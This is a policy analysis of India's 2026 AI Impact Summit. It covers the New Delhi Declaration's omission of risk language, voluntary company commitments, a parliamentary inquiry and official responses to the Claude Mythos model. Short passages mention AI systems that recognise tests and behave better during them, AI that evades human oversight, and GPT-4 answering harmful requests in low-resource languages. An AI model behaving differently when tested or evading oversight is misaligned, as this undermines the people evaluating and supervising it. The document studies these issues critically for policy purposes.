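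Vaishnaw's later change of mind on regulation is weaker evidence. Business Today's *‘Time has come’* (2026) reported that when he promised the consultation paper in October 2026, he also stressed training, so that no section of society would be left behind. Someone who thought AGI was decades away could have made the same announcement. That month, CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) quoted analysts who defended India's priorities. They argued that India was not yet pushing the frontier, so wider adoption and its consequences were a more immediate concern. That argument is reasonable for this year's budget, but if Altman's timetable is right, it is much less reasonable for any plan that runs past 2028.

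## The New Delhi Declaration and the disappearance of the word "risk"

The declaration that governments adopted at the New Delhi summit is dated 19 February 2026, the day Amodei, Altman and Hassabis gave their forecasts. Diplomats had settled the wording at least nine days earlier, so the declaration was not a response to the forecasts. The English text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has fewer than 1,000 words and does not contain "risk", "safety", "harm", "misuse", "frontier", "AGI" or "superintelligence".

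A word count can miss dangers described in other terms, but the declaration doesn't mention keeping biological weapons out of reach or keeping people in control of machines. The closest it comes is half a sentence on security.

### Three themes and seven working groups

India organised the summit around three *sutras*, or themes: People, Planet and Progress. (The governance guidelines also call their seven principles *sutras*.) Seven working groups of countries and international organisations, which India called *chakras*, or wheels, came under these themes. Nidhi Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* lists their subjects as human capital, inclusion, trusted AI, resilience, science, democratising AI resources, and social good.

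The declaration has a short section for each group. In most sections, the signatories explain why a subject matters and then acknowledge a voluntary scheme.

| Part of the declaration | What the signatories agreed | Voluntary scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Democratizing AI Resources | All countries need affordable access to the resources behind AI | Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| Economic Growth and Social Good | Wide use of AI can drive development; open-source tools can help "where appropriate" | Global AI Impact Commons, for copying successful uses |
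| Secure and Trusted AI | Security, voluntary measures by industry and technical solutions are important | Trusted AI Commons, with a guidance note |
| Science | Researchers need better access to AI infrastructure | International network of AI-for-science institutions |
| Access for Social Empowerment | AI can bring knowledge and services to everyone | A platform for sharing what works |
| Human Capital | Workers and officials need AI skills | Guiding principles on reskilling, and a workforce playbook |
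| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI's demand for energy and resources is growing, so efficiency matters | Guiding principles, and a playbook on infrastructure |

The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the declaration. The signatories mostly "take note" of the schemes, which in United Nations usage expresses neither approval nor disapproval, so a government could sign the declaration without supporting any of them. Many apparently did, since about 90 countries endorsed the declaration, but only 22 signed the charter and 24 endorsed the principles on reskilling, according to *India AI Summit*, a commentary from the Centre for Public Policy Research in Kochi.

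The declaration does not allude to AGI either. The signatories called AI "an inflection point in the trajectory of technological evolution", a description that would fit electricity equally well. In the section on human capital, they proposed training people for an "AI driven economy". That makes sense if there will be jobs to retrain for, but the signatories did not consider what to do if AI can eventually do those jobs too.

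### "Potential security aspects"

The declaration's "Secure and Trusted AI" section has three sentences. The second contains the only passage that could cover frontier risk: "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important".

This wording is very weak. "Security" can mean protecting people from an AI system or protecting the system from thieves and hackers, and the phrase "security in AI systems" later in the same sentence suggests the second meaning. "Potential" leaves open whether there is a problem at all. The signatories also set no date for deepening the understanding and assigned nobody to do it.

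An AFP report, published in Khaleej Times as *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*, described the declaration as cautious on dangers "from misinformation and surveillance to fears of the creation of devastating new pathogens". The declaration mentions none of these, though the report could have led some readers to think it did.

The rest of the sentence recommends voluntary measures by industry, technical solutions and policy frameworks "that enable innovation". This closely resembles India's own governance guidelines, which include voluntary commitments and techno-legal tools. Balaraman Ravindran, who chaired the committee behind those guidelines, also chaired the summit's working group on safe and trusted AI, with Brazil and Japan as co-chairs.

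His group's main product was the Trusted AI Commons, a shared online library for people who need to check AI systems. CPPR describes its planned contents as evaluation tools, benchmarks, auditing instruments, methods for reducing bias and frameworks for red-teaming. India will host a small secretariat, an informal steering group will meet twice a year, and contributors will join voluntarily. A health ministry in Tanzania that is about to buy a diagnostic system could use the library to find a test of whether the system works equally well for men and women, instead of inventing one.

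That would be useful, and few countries can afford to build such tests themselves. But in June 2026 Ravindran said that the Commons had not received enough money to develop anything of its own, so for now it would collect and publicise other people's work. It had not yet opened to the public.

A library is also poorly suited to dealing with the most dangerous abilities of AI models. A good test of whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen may contain information that nobody should publish, and a developer who has seen the questions can train a model to pass. Testers also need access to the model, time on powerful computers and specialists in biology, none of which the Commons supplies. A small safety institute could still use the Commons to learn which methods others trust.

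The group also produced a guidance note on governance that lists issues a national AI policy should address, including computing power, training and regulation. Ravindran said that almost none of the 22 countries that endorsed the note would have done so if it had told governments what to do.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The table compares the declaration with three earlier texts that India signed: the Bletchley Declaration, the ministers' statement from Seoul and the leaders' statement from Paris.

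| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic harm | "Serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or not | "Severe risks", including help with biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight | Not mentioned; a promise to address risks to the integrity of information | Not mentioned; "potential security aspects" |
| Frontier models | The main subject | The main subject of the safety part, with a plan to define thresholds for severe risk | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
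| Safety testing | A duty of frontier developers | A shared task of governments and developers | Earlier voluntary commitments noted | Tools and benchmarks in a voluntary library |
| Access and development | A short passage on helping developing countries | One of three aims, beside safety and innovation | Narrowing digital divides is the first priority | Most of the text |

Most of the change happened between May 2024 and the Paris summit in February 2025, a year before India's summit, when catastrophic harm, frontier models and new work on testing all dropped out. *The India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Deshmukh, Kak and colleagues, 2026) made a similar point a month before the New Delhi meeting, saying that the original vision of a "safety" summit had become diluted over time. Deshmukh and colleagues work on AI policy and are critical of the industry, so they were not trying to excuse the hosts.

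The New Delhi Declaration left out most of the language on safety and rights that was still in the Paris statement. In Paris, leaders had praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on AI safety. They had also referred to human rights, which the New Delhi text does not mention. India shares responsibility for the Paris statement with France because it co-chaired that summit.

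The Seoul statement, which India signed about two months after approving the IndiaAI Mission, matters most for judging India's choices. In it, ministers gave several paragraphs each to safety, innovation and inclusion, so governments did not have to drop severe risks to make room for development. An Indian official in 2026 could have copied a sentence on biological weapons from the statement.

In *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?*, a Carnegie India podcast, Singh and Ravindran (2026) both rejected the idea that the summit abandoned safety. Ravindran argued that poorer countries stand to gain basic health care and schooling from AI, and that it would have been wrong to start the conversation with "a 0.0001 percent existential risk".

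His argument depends almost entirely on that number. At 0.0001 per cent, or one in a million, the expected loss among eight billion people is 8,000 lives, which deserves some attention, but better clinics would easily save more. At 5 per cent, it is 400 million lives. Five per cent was the median answer when Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely an extremely bad long-run outcome was, with human extinction as the example. Ravindran's own committee had cited that survey in the governance guidelines, for its forecast that AI would outperform people. He probably used his figure to mean "tiny", and the researchers may well be wrong. But the two figures differ by a factor of 50,000, and a summit text that omits the subject gives governments no reason to find out which is closer to the truth.

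He is more convincing when he says that a minister with no working hospitals will not listen for long to a talk about extinction. But that is a reason for discussing extinction after other topics, and the declaration leaves it out altogether.

Ravindran also said that more than 60 per cent of the summit's events dealt with "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters". Carnegie India's summary of the episode changed this list to safety, trust and cross-border collaboration, which makes the figure seem like stronger evidence of attention to safety than it is. Access was the summit's main theme, so the total could exceed 60 per cent even if very few sessions were about safety.

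Some of those sessions did deal with severe risks. *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026), by DGA Group, a consultancy that advises companies on government policy, reported that weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control were much discussed at side events but largely absent from the public discussions among political and industry leaders.

### Drafts and negotiators

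The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments meet, sent its officials a version of the text on 10 February. That version, *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), is almost identical to the final declaration. Editors later corrected "complimentarily" to "complementarity" and "work to fostering" to "work to foster", changed one American spelling, added a comma and filled in the list of countries. The Council circulated the same text again on 13 February for the European Commission to endorse under the procedure for non-binding instruments.

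The 10 February version is labelled "revised", so at least one draft must have preceded it, but none seems to be public. The European side had little time to influence the text. The Council of the EU's *Commission's intention to enter into discussions* (2026) is dated 15 January, less than four weeks before this nearly final version.

DGA Group gives the only detailed account of what changed, and it does not name its sources. It reports that negotiators renamed the "AI *Safety*Ommons" the Trusted AI Commons. It also notes that the declaration omits "inclusivity", a theme of Modi's speech, and says that outside pressure seems to have softened some provisions. It adds that the EU reportedly withheld support from some of the summit's schemes because it thought they duplicated the United Nations' work.

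The February draft already has "Trusted AI Commons" and lacks "inclusivity", so both changes came before 10 February and neither was a last-minute concession at the summit.

The declaration's headings also differ from the names of India's working groups. The section matching the "Safe and Trusted AI" group is called "Secure and Trusted AI", and the one matching the group on inclusion is called "Access for Social Empowerment". Neither "inclusive" nor "inclusion" appears in the text, although India had used both for years to describe its whole approach to AI. It seems unlikely that Indian officials would have removed these words without being asked.

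The most obvious explanation for the disappearance of "risk" is the influence of the United States. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House's science and technology office, led the US delegation. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) attacked "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity", and said that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" protects established companies and shuts out developing countries. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he told the delegates. He welcomed the change in the summits' names from "safety" to "action" to "impact", but wondered whether it was more than cosmetic.

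His government had refused to sign the Paris text, titled "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". The New Delhi text contains neither "inclusive" nor "sustainable". It includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty" and leaves security largely to industry. The United States signed it but, according to CPPR, did not endorse the Trusted AI Commons.

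All this fits American pressure very well but doesn't prove it. Indian drafters may have anticipated the objection and removed the words themselves, or another government may have asked for some of the changes. Ravindran recalled that his working group argued over wording and mechanisms but not over substance. He said his co-chairs from Brazil and Japan agreed from the start that regulation should not hold back AI adoption.

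The old name of the Commons shifts some responsibility away from India. If DGA Group is right, the organisers were willing to put "safety" in the title of their main governance project and gave it up in negotiation. That would explain why the word "safety" disappeared better than it would explain why the subject did. Under either name, the Commons was mainly a library of tools for countries that use AI, and there is no sign that India proposed a sentence on catastrophic harm that others struck out.

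### The promises from companies

The summit also produced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, although the declaration does not use the word "frontier". By CPPR's count, thirteen developers signed, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and four of the model builders that the IndiaAI Mission supports (Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket). Ravindran said two companies had declined but did not name them.

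The companies made two promises:

1. They will study how people use AI in practice and publish anonymised, combined results, to help governments understand its effects on jobs, skills and productivity. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* gives the deadline as the next summit.
2. They will improve how they evaluate their systems in different languages, cultures and local settings.

The companies are to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a transparency scheme that began with the G7 countries, but they will face no penalty if they don't.

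Neither commitment is about dangerous abilities, though Fortune (2026) called them "a pair of safety commitments". Publishing combined usage data is a good way to learn what most people do with AI, but combining the data hides the rare person who is trying to make a weapon. If one conversation in 100 million concerns a pathogen, no table of averages will show it.

The second promise could do more for safety than its wording suggests. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* gives the promise's title as "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations". The text lets each company choose what to test, so a company could satisfy it by checking whether a chatbot gives good farming advice in Marathi. But researchers at Brown University found in 2023 that GPT-4 often answered harmful requests in languages such as Zulu after refusing the same requests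 in English. A company that took the promise seriously would repeat its tests for weapons-related help in Hindi, Tamil and Bengali. DGA Group understood the promise in roughly this way, as extending safety testing to more languages.

Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026), in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, called this commitment the first of its kind and credited it to years of research and advocacy. The commitment is probably the summit's most original contribution to testing. Developers in San Francisco had little commercial reason to evaluate a model in Odia. India was well placed to ask them to because it had a huge number of users.

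The New Delhi promises look weaker than those made in Seoul. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), companies including Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Meta agreed to set thresholds beyond which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those thresholds. Those promises were also voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds, but an outsider could read a company's framework and ask whether the company had followed it. The New Delhi promises did not cancel the Seoul ones, but they added nothing to them, and India did not ask companies to report on whether they had kept them.

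Ravindran defended the result by arguing that governments can't make good policy about something nobody measures. He also counted lost jobs as a safety issue, because a company that hands a job entirely to AI is trusting it to act alone before it is ready. That definition is reasonable, and under it the first promise does concern safety. The dispute over whether New Delhi neglected safety is therefore partly about what "safety" means. The declaration more clearly neglected frontier risk, since neither promise would require a company to find out whether its model can help with an attack.

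### What 92 signatures are worth

India had expected to publish the declaration on Friday 20 February. That day Vaishnaw claimed a "huge consensus" and more than 70 signatories, and said he hoped to pass 80, according to Arab News' *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026). The government released the text a day late, saying it was waiting for more countries. The February draft supports that explanation, because the wording needed no more work.

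On 21 February, 88 countries and international organisations had joined the declaration, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Vaishnaw said these were 86 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a United Nations agency. Bangladesh brought the total to 89, the number given in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, when IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported 91, the total officials have quoted since. The foreign ministry's list has 92 names because it includes Colombia, which appears out of alphabetical order and may have been added late.

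By number of signatories, the declaration was a clear success. The Wire had reported that 61 countries backed the Paris statement, which the United States and Britain refused to sign. Both signed in New Delhi, as did China, and MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, called the outcome a diplomatic victory. The signatories include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and the United States and Cuba.

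That last fact also shows the document's weakness, since governments at war with each other can agree on a text that requires nothing of them. Takshashila Institution's *The India AI Impact Summit, Beyond the Headlines* (2026) argues that getting 89 parties to agree inevitably made the framing "broad and generic", but also that the declaration was more significant because AI had improved so much in the preceding weeks.

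Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was harsher, telling AFP that the declaration was "another round of generic voluntary promises" (Free Malaysia Today, 2026). She saw American support for it as evidence that the industry approved of the agenda. JURIST's *India AI Impact Summit draws criticism* (2026) reports Amnesty International's objection that voluntary pledges are no substitute for enforceable rules on predictive policing, biometric surveillance and automated welfare.

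Kak and Amnesty mostly wanted protection from harms that AI already causes, so restoring the Bletchley language would not have satisfied them. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had a different complaint before the summit. It noted that AI systems may recognise a test and behave better during it, and argued that safety is essential to all seven areas and should not be one theme among them. The final text disappointed both kinds of critic because it has neither enforceable rights nor a plan for the most capable models.

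Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long campaigned for AI safety, welcomed the outcome with reservations. A reasonable argument for that position is that governments often begin with vague promises and make them firmer later, which they can do only if they keep meeting. DGA Group reported that safety researchers were already looking beyond the summits, partly to an international association that Russell leads, where Chinese experts take a larger part.

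The organisers' best argument is that no text on AI can do much without both the United States and China, whose companies build the leading models. If a sentence on catastrophic harm would have kept the United States from signing, they could defend leaving it out. Brookings (2026) saw the American signature as a hopeful sign that Washington may accept voluntary cooperation even while it opposes formal global governance.

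But both countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which included the word "catastrophic", so they had once been able to agree on a text that mentioned risk. Of the 28 countries that signed at Bletchley, all but Nigeria and Turkey are also on the New Delhi list. The relevant change since Bletchley was the new government in Washington. The need for consensus therefore helps explain why India avoided the subject in February 2026, but it is much weaker evidence that the subject divides rich countries from poor ones, or the United States from China. Britain's decision to sign is harder to explain, because it had complained that the Paris text did not deal adequately with national security, and the New Delhi text did no better.

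India could also have addressed risk in a separate document, as the working groups did with their more specific proposals. Willing countries could endorse these documents, which included words missing from the main declaration. CPPR lists an Alliance for Advancing Inclusion Through AI, which 20 countries joined, and a playbook on "equitable" transitions written with the International Labour Organization. The 22 countries behind the Trusted AI Commons included Britain, France, Japan, Canada and Singapore, but not the United States. India could have offered the same countries a short statement on testing whether frontier models help with biological weapons, while keeping all 92 endorsements of the main declaration.

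It might not have attracted many signatures, and it might have annoyed the American delegation in a week when India was signing a separate AI declaration with Washington and joining Pax Silica, an American-led group on the supply of chips and minerals. In that declaration, the two governments promised an approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation". India wanted investment and access to American chips, so it had good trade and diplomatic reasons to avoid a quarrel, but those reasons have no bearing on how dangerous the models are.

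## Parliament's inquiry and official statements after the summit

A parliamentary committee questioned officials from 25 ministries, departments and agencies about AI between January 2025 and January 2026. Because MPs chose the questions, the inquiry was a chance to hear officials discuss subjects they might prefer to avoid in speeches.

Nishikant Dubey of the ruling BJP chairs the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, whose members come from both houses and several parties. The IT ministry attended all five of the committee's hearings, and the committee presented its report on 30 March 2026.

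| Hearing | Witnesses besides the IT ministry |
|---|---|
| 9 January 2025 | None |
| 5 March 2025 | Renewable energy, financial services, revenue |
| 26 June 2025 | Home, defence and its research agency DRDO, power |
| 5 January 2026 | Telecoms, tourism, culture, law, agriculture, sport |
| 27 January 2026 | Aviation, company affairs, tax, personnel, and several investigating agencies |

The witness list includes no AI company and no independent researcher. The last hearing took place three weeks before the New Delhi summit, so MPs could not question officials in person about the forecasts that Altman and Hassabis made there. The IT ministry sent the committee some written answers after the summit.

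### What MPs asked

MPs mostly asked about harms their constituents might notice. They wanted to know how many jobs AI would affect, whether foreign chatbots gave biased answers, and how women could get fake intimate images taken down. They also asked whether hackers could reach the power grid through a rooftop solar panel.

The June 2025 hearing brought in the ministries responsible for security. According to NewsDrum's *Parliamentary panel deliberates on India's preparedness amid AI's emergence*, someone asked the home secretary how AI could help stop illegal border crossings, and a BJP member and an opposition member began to argue. An opposition MP objected when an official mentioned claims that West Bengal had not provided land for a border fence. Dubey said afterwards that AI was also becoming a threat, "with deep fakes and other sinister dimensions".

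The IT ministry's written answers often repeated its publicity. When the committee asked whether sensitive data could reach foreign servers through ChatGPT, the ministry described the IndiaAI Mission and its GPUs but didn't say whether the data could leak. The report lists the Mission's seven parts at least five times.

Other witnesses were more candid. The Enforcement Directorate, which investigates money laundering, said that criminals were using AI and that it had no AI tools of its own. The defence ministry said India had a "strategic dependence" on imported GPUs that the government had to end. Vaishnaw was much more relaxed about chips when he spoke at Davos.

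### AGI and frontier risk in the evidence

The chapters containing the ministries' evidence do not use the terms "general intelligence", "superintelligence", "existential" or "loss of control". "Frontier" appears several times, but never to describe a risk. It is in the titles of the summit's company commitments and a United Nations index of technological readiness. The Indian company Krutrim plans a family of "frontier AI models", and the home ministry uses "frontiers" to mean India's borders.

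The MPs don't ask about AGI in those chapters either. The officials therefore weren't dodging the subject, and their silence is weaker evidence of their views than a refusal to answer would have been. The lack of questions does show that MPs did not yet think to ask the government about AGI, even in a year-long inquiry into the effects of AI.

The exception was the tourism ministry's secretary, who told the committee that "six machines know more than all eight billion people on the planet", meaning six large language models. The secretary said that people had so far produced new ideas and passed them on to others, but that machines might now take over that role. The secretary also said that by 2048 an ordinary computer would have the power of all human brains combined. The secretary called the future "extremely inspiring, also extremely scary", and said that within ten years there would be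 a cure for every disease and a teacher for every child.

This clearly alludes to machines that surpass people, since nobody expected electricity to generate ideas. It also includes a date, but for computing power rather than AGI.

The figures are unreliable. The secretary said that an average $1,000 computer had matched the human brain the year before, at 10<sup>16</sup> calculations a second. That takes about ten H100 chips, which each cost tens of thousands of dollars. Getting from one brain to eight billion by 2048 would also require computing power per dollar to double about every nine months for 24 years, much faster than it has in recent decades.

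The policy that followed was modest. The secretary wanted AI to plan foreign tourists' itineraries and help them book hotels. In written answers, the tourism ministry said AI would have minimal impact on employment in the sector and would not make tour guides redundant, though it had not yet assessed how many jobs might be lost.

The secretary also said that language models had "made the cost of expertise free" and that anyone could now build on it. The secretary did not conclude that expertise that is free for a hotel-booking service is also free for someone who wants to do harm. Three weeks later, the Finance Ministry's economists made nearly the same observation about CRISPR kits and considered it a reason to worry about pathogens.

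### How the ministries described threats

The IT ministry told the committee that existing laws "adequately covered" risks such as bias, loss of privacy and misinformation. It said the Information Technology Act applies to offences such as hacking and cyber terrorism whether or not the offender used AI. Cyber terrorism can carry a life sentence under the Act.

When MPs asked who audits AI models for accuracy, the ministry mentioned research projects, an auditing framework for public-sector AI and a consultation paper from the stock market regulator. It also cited CERT-In guidelines on an AI "bill of materials", a document that lists a model's design, training data sources and known vulnerabilities. Such a list would help a buyer compare suppliers, but it wouldn't reveal an ability that the developer had not looked for.

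The home ministry was more worried. It told MPs that criminals were using AI to clone voices, write phishing emails, build fake banking apps and deploy malware that adapts "with minimal human effort". It was especially concerned about AI-generated images of child abuse and about blackmail with fake sexual images.

The home ministry, which is in charge of the police, also disagreed with the IT ministry about what to do. The home ministry, which appeared before the committee in June 2025, wanted consultations between ministries to lead to "Mandatory guidelines" on building and using AI, and said India needed to enact regulatory frameworks. The guidelines the IT ministry published that November were voluntary, so the home ministry seems not to have prevailed on this point.

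The Home Ministry's own plans for AI could cause harm too. A new police system would predict where crimes might happen and give risk scores to repeat offenders. The Finance Ministry's economists later proposed strict limits on this kind of predictive policing.

The defence ministry came closest to discussing loss of control. It listed lethal autonomous weapons among the fields that state companies, universities and start-ups were researching. When the committee asked about the risks, the ministry replied that nobody can fully verify the decisions of machine-learning systems, which "are likely to result in unintended outcomes". It preferred systems that make recommendations and leave the decision to a person.

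That is a serious admission from a ministry that wants such weapons. But it concerns machines that make mistakes, while the Bletchley and Seoul texts also covered AI that evades human oversight. Reddy reports in *#155 A sneak peak into the Indian Government's thinking on AI* that the committee asked the ministry to explain how it would overcome the problems it had admitted.

Biological agents came up as a danger only once in this evidence, when the defence ministry said its scientists use AI to interpret readings from chemical and biological detectors. The ministries did not discuss whether AI could help someone make a pathogen.

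The power ministry offered the most useful precedent in a reply about electricity meters. MPs had heard that contractors were installing Chinese smart meters that hackers could exploit. The ministry replied that since 2020 it had required laboratories in India to test imported power equipment for hidden malware. Equipment from countries the government considers sensitive also needs its approval before import.

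India therefore requires foreign technology to be tested before use in a sector where a failure could be disastrous. It has no such rule for foreign AI models, even though a model could be just as important to a bank or a ministry. Models are harder to test, because a laboratory can compare a meter's software with a specification, but nobody has a full specification of what a large model can do.

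### "Kinetic enabler" and the economic forecasts

Early in the report, the committee calls AI "a kinetic enabler to leapfrog traditional development barriers". "Kinetic" here seems to mean that AI gets development moving. Reddy takes the phrase as a sign that the government cares more about spreading AI than about competing to build it. Officials could have said the same of railways or electricity, so the phrase doesn't count as an allusion to AGI.

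The report supports this optimism with several forecasts of what AI will add to India's economy.

| Forecast | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| The report's opening paragraph | Up to $500 billion | 2025 |
| IT ministry, citing EY and Accenture | $359–438 billion | Early 2030s |
| An industry report on generative AI alone | Up to $1.5 trillion | 2030 |
| The report's introduction and the IT ministry | $967 billion | 2035 |

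These forecasts can't all be right if they measure the same thing. AI would then add more by 2025 than by the early 2030s, and one type of AI would add more by 2030 than all AI would by 2035. The $1.5 trillion may be a total over several years and the smaller figures may be for a single year, but the report doesn't explain this.

The introduction also gives $967 billion as 10 per cent of India's target of a $5 trillion economy, but it is 19 per cent. The 10 per cent figure probably belongs to the estimate of $450–500 billion, which it follows in a later passage.

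That estimate was for 2025 and would have equaled about an eighth of the Indian economy. The year had ended three months before the committee presented its report, but nobody seems to have checked whether the estimate was correct. The IT ministry also cited a study by the research institute ICRIER that put AI's immediate value at only $67–70 billion.

The evidence on employment is also inconsistent. The IT ministry told MPs that AI "is not leading to any job losses", but it also cited an estimate that AI would fully automate 24 per cent of tasks. The law ministry's Department of Legal Affairs said automation threatened routine and low-skilled jobs. For 2027, the report predicts 4.7 million new technology jobs in one place and 2.3 million new AI jobs in another, though the first figure may cover a wider range of work.

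The inconsistencies matter because these figures were the main quantitative case for the government's approach. If the ministry had compared the forecasts, it would have had to ask how capable each one assumed AI would become, which might have led it to consider AGI.

### The committee's recommendations

The committee mostly favoured expanding AI. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary*, the committee recommended more data centres and AI laboratories, AI lessons from the early years of school, and fellowships in every university. It identified access to data as the biggest obstacle.

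The committee named deepfakes, cyber threats, surveillance and financial fraud as misuses of AI. It asked the government to consider a comprehensive law against the misuse of AI, and age limits on some online platforms. This went further than the IT ministry, which had just told the committee that existing law was adequate.

The committee also urged the government to speed up work on draft rules for AI-generated content. According to the committee's own report, the final rules had come into force on 20 February, five weeks before the report was adopted. The recommendation still makes sense if it was about enforcing those rules.

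Ministries normally have three months to tell a committee what they have done about its recommendations. By October, the government had a more urgent reason to act than a committee report, and Vaishnaw promised a consultation on regulation. This was the clearest public move towards a law.

### Mythos and the change in official language

In April 2026, Nirmala Sitharaman, the finance minister, called the heads of India's banks to a meeting about cyber risks from advanced AI models, according to Rediff's *Banks Review Cybersecurity Amid AI Threat Concerns* (2026). Her immediate concern was Claude Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Banks and attackers can both use this skill, but a bank has to find and fix every serious flaw because an attacker needs only one to break in.

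Kawale and Panda (2026) reported in *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* that the Reserve Bank then told banks to assess the threat from Mythos by 30 June. The step was notable because the regulator had set a deadline for dealing with the abilities of a particular frontier model. According to Free Press Journal's *RBI Says It is Prepared for Cybersecurity Threats from Mythos AI*, deputy governor Swaminathan J said the central bank was fully equipped to handle such threats, a bold claim given that very few people outside Anthropic had been able to study the model.

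The three men who had done most to frame the summit also changed their language, but to different degrees. Modi left cyberattacks out of his opening speech in February but raised them with the G7 in June. By July, Krishnan was seeking access to Project Glasswing. Vaishnaw still focused on deepfakes when he promised the consultation in October.

These statements concerned what existing models could already do, so they are not evidence that officials had come to accept Altman's or Hassabis's dates.

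By November, officials were warning about AI that acts on its own. The home ministry's cybercrime centre said criminals were using AI agents to hack financial systems, steal money and erase the evidence (Ranjan, *MHA’s I4C warns banks, fintech firms of AI-powered cyberattacks and machine-speed fraud*, 2026). The thieves moved the money quickly through accounts at several banks (Hindustan Times, *Cert-In, I4C warn financial firms of AI-driven cyberattacks, unauthorised fund transfers*, 2026). CERT-In also issued a new warning to banks and other lenders about the attacks, which IANS calls "Crafty Falcon" (*CERT-In warns financial firms as AI-driven 'Crafty Falcon' cyberattacks escalate*, 2026).

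In June 2025 the home ministry mainly described AI as something that helps criminals deceive people. Sixteen months later its cybercrime centre was warning about agents that carry out the break-in themselves. Shortly before the summit, Krishnan had said that a takeover by agents was "still far off". Agents robbing banks would fall far short of a takeover, but would go well beyond the uncertain practical use he had described.

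### Whether policy changed

Access to foreign models changed the most after the summit. At Davos, Vaishnaw had said that India could continue with its own models if another country switched off a large one. CERT-In has since obtained Mythos for controlled trials, according to Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. The agency uses small amounts of data in an isolated environment to avoid exposing sensitive information, and expects to expand the trials if they prove useful.

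India could easily lose this kind of access. The United States had already cut off foreign users of Mythos once, in June, and India could not stop it from doing so again. A sensible government would use the trials to fix as many flaws as possible while it still has access, and to learn which of those flaws Indian models could have found.

Testing changed less. CERT-In is using Mythos to check software and is not testing the model itself. The agency could also test whether Mythos would help someone make a biological weapon, but it would need help from biologists because its own specialists work on computer security.

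That help might have come from the AI Safety Institute. The IT ministry told the committee that the institute had received more than 90 applications from possible partners, and that the Mission had chosen five projects from its second call for safety research. But the bodies that responded publicly to Mythos were the Finance Ministry, the Reserve Bank and CERT-In, all of which already had duties involving banks or computer security. The government probably moved fastest on cyberattacks because it had agencies with staff, powers and an obvious reason to act. It has no equivalent agency for dealing with a model that can design a pathogen.

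Officials kept the development framing during these months and added cybersecurity to it. In July Krishnan still called the government's attitude to AI "extremely positive", and in November Vaishnaw repeated his aim of making India the world's capital for AI applications. In February Vaishnaw had promised that a second phase of the Mission would bring "a new level of safety", but the changes to the Mission that officials described in October concerned how it buys and rents out GPU time.
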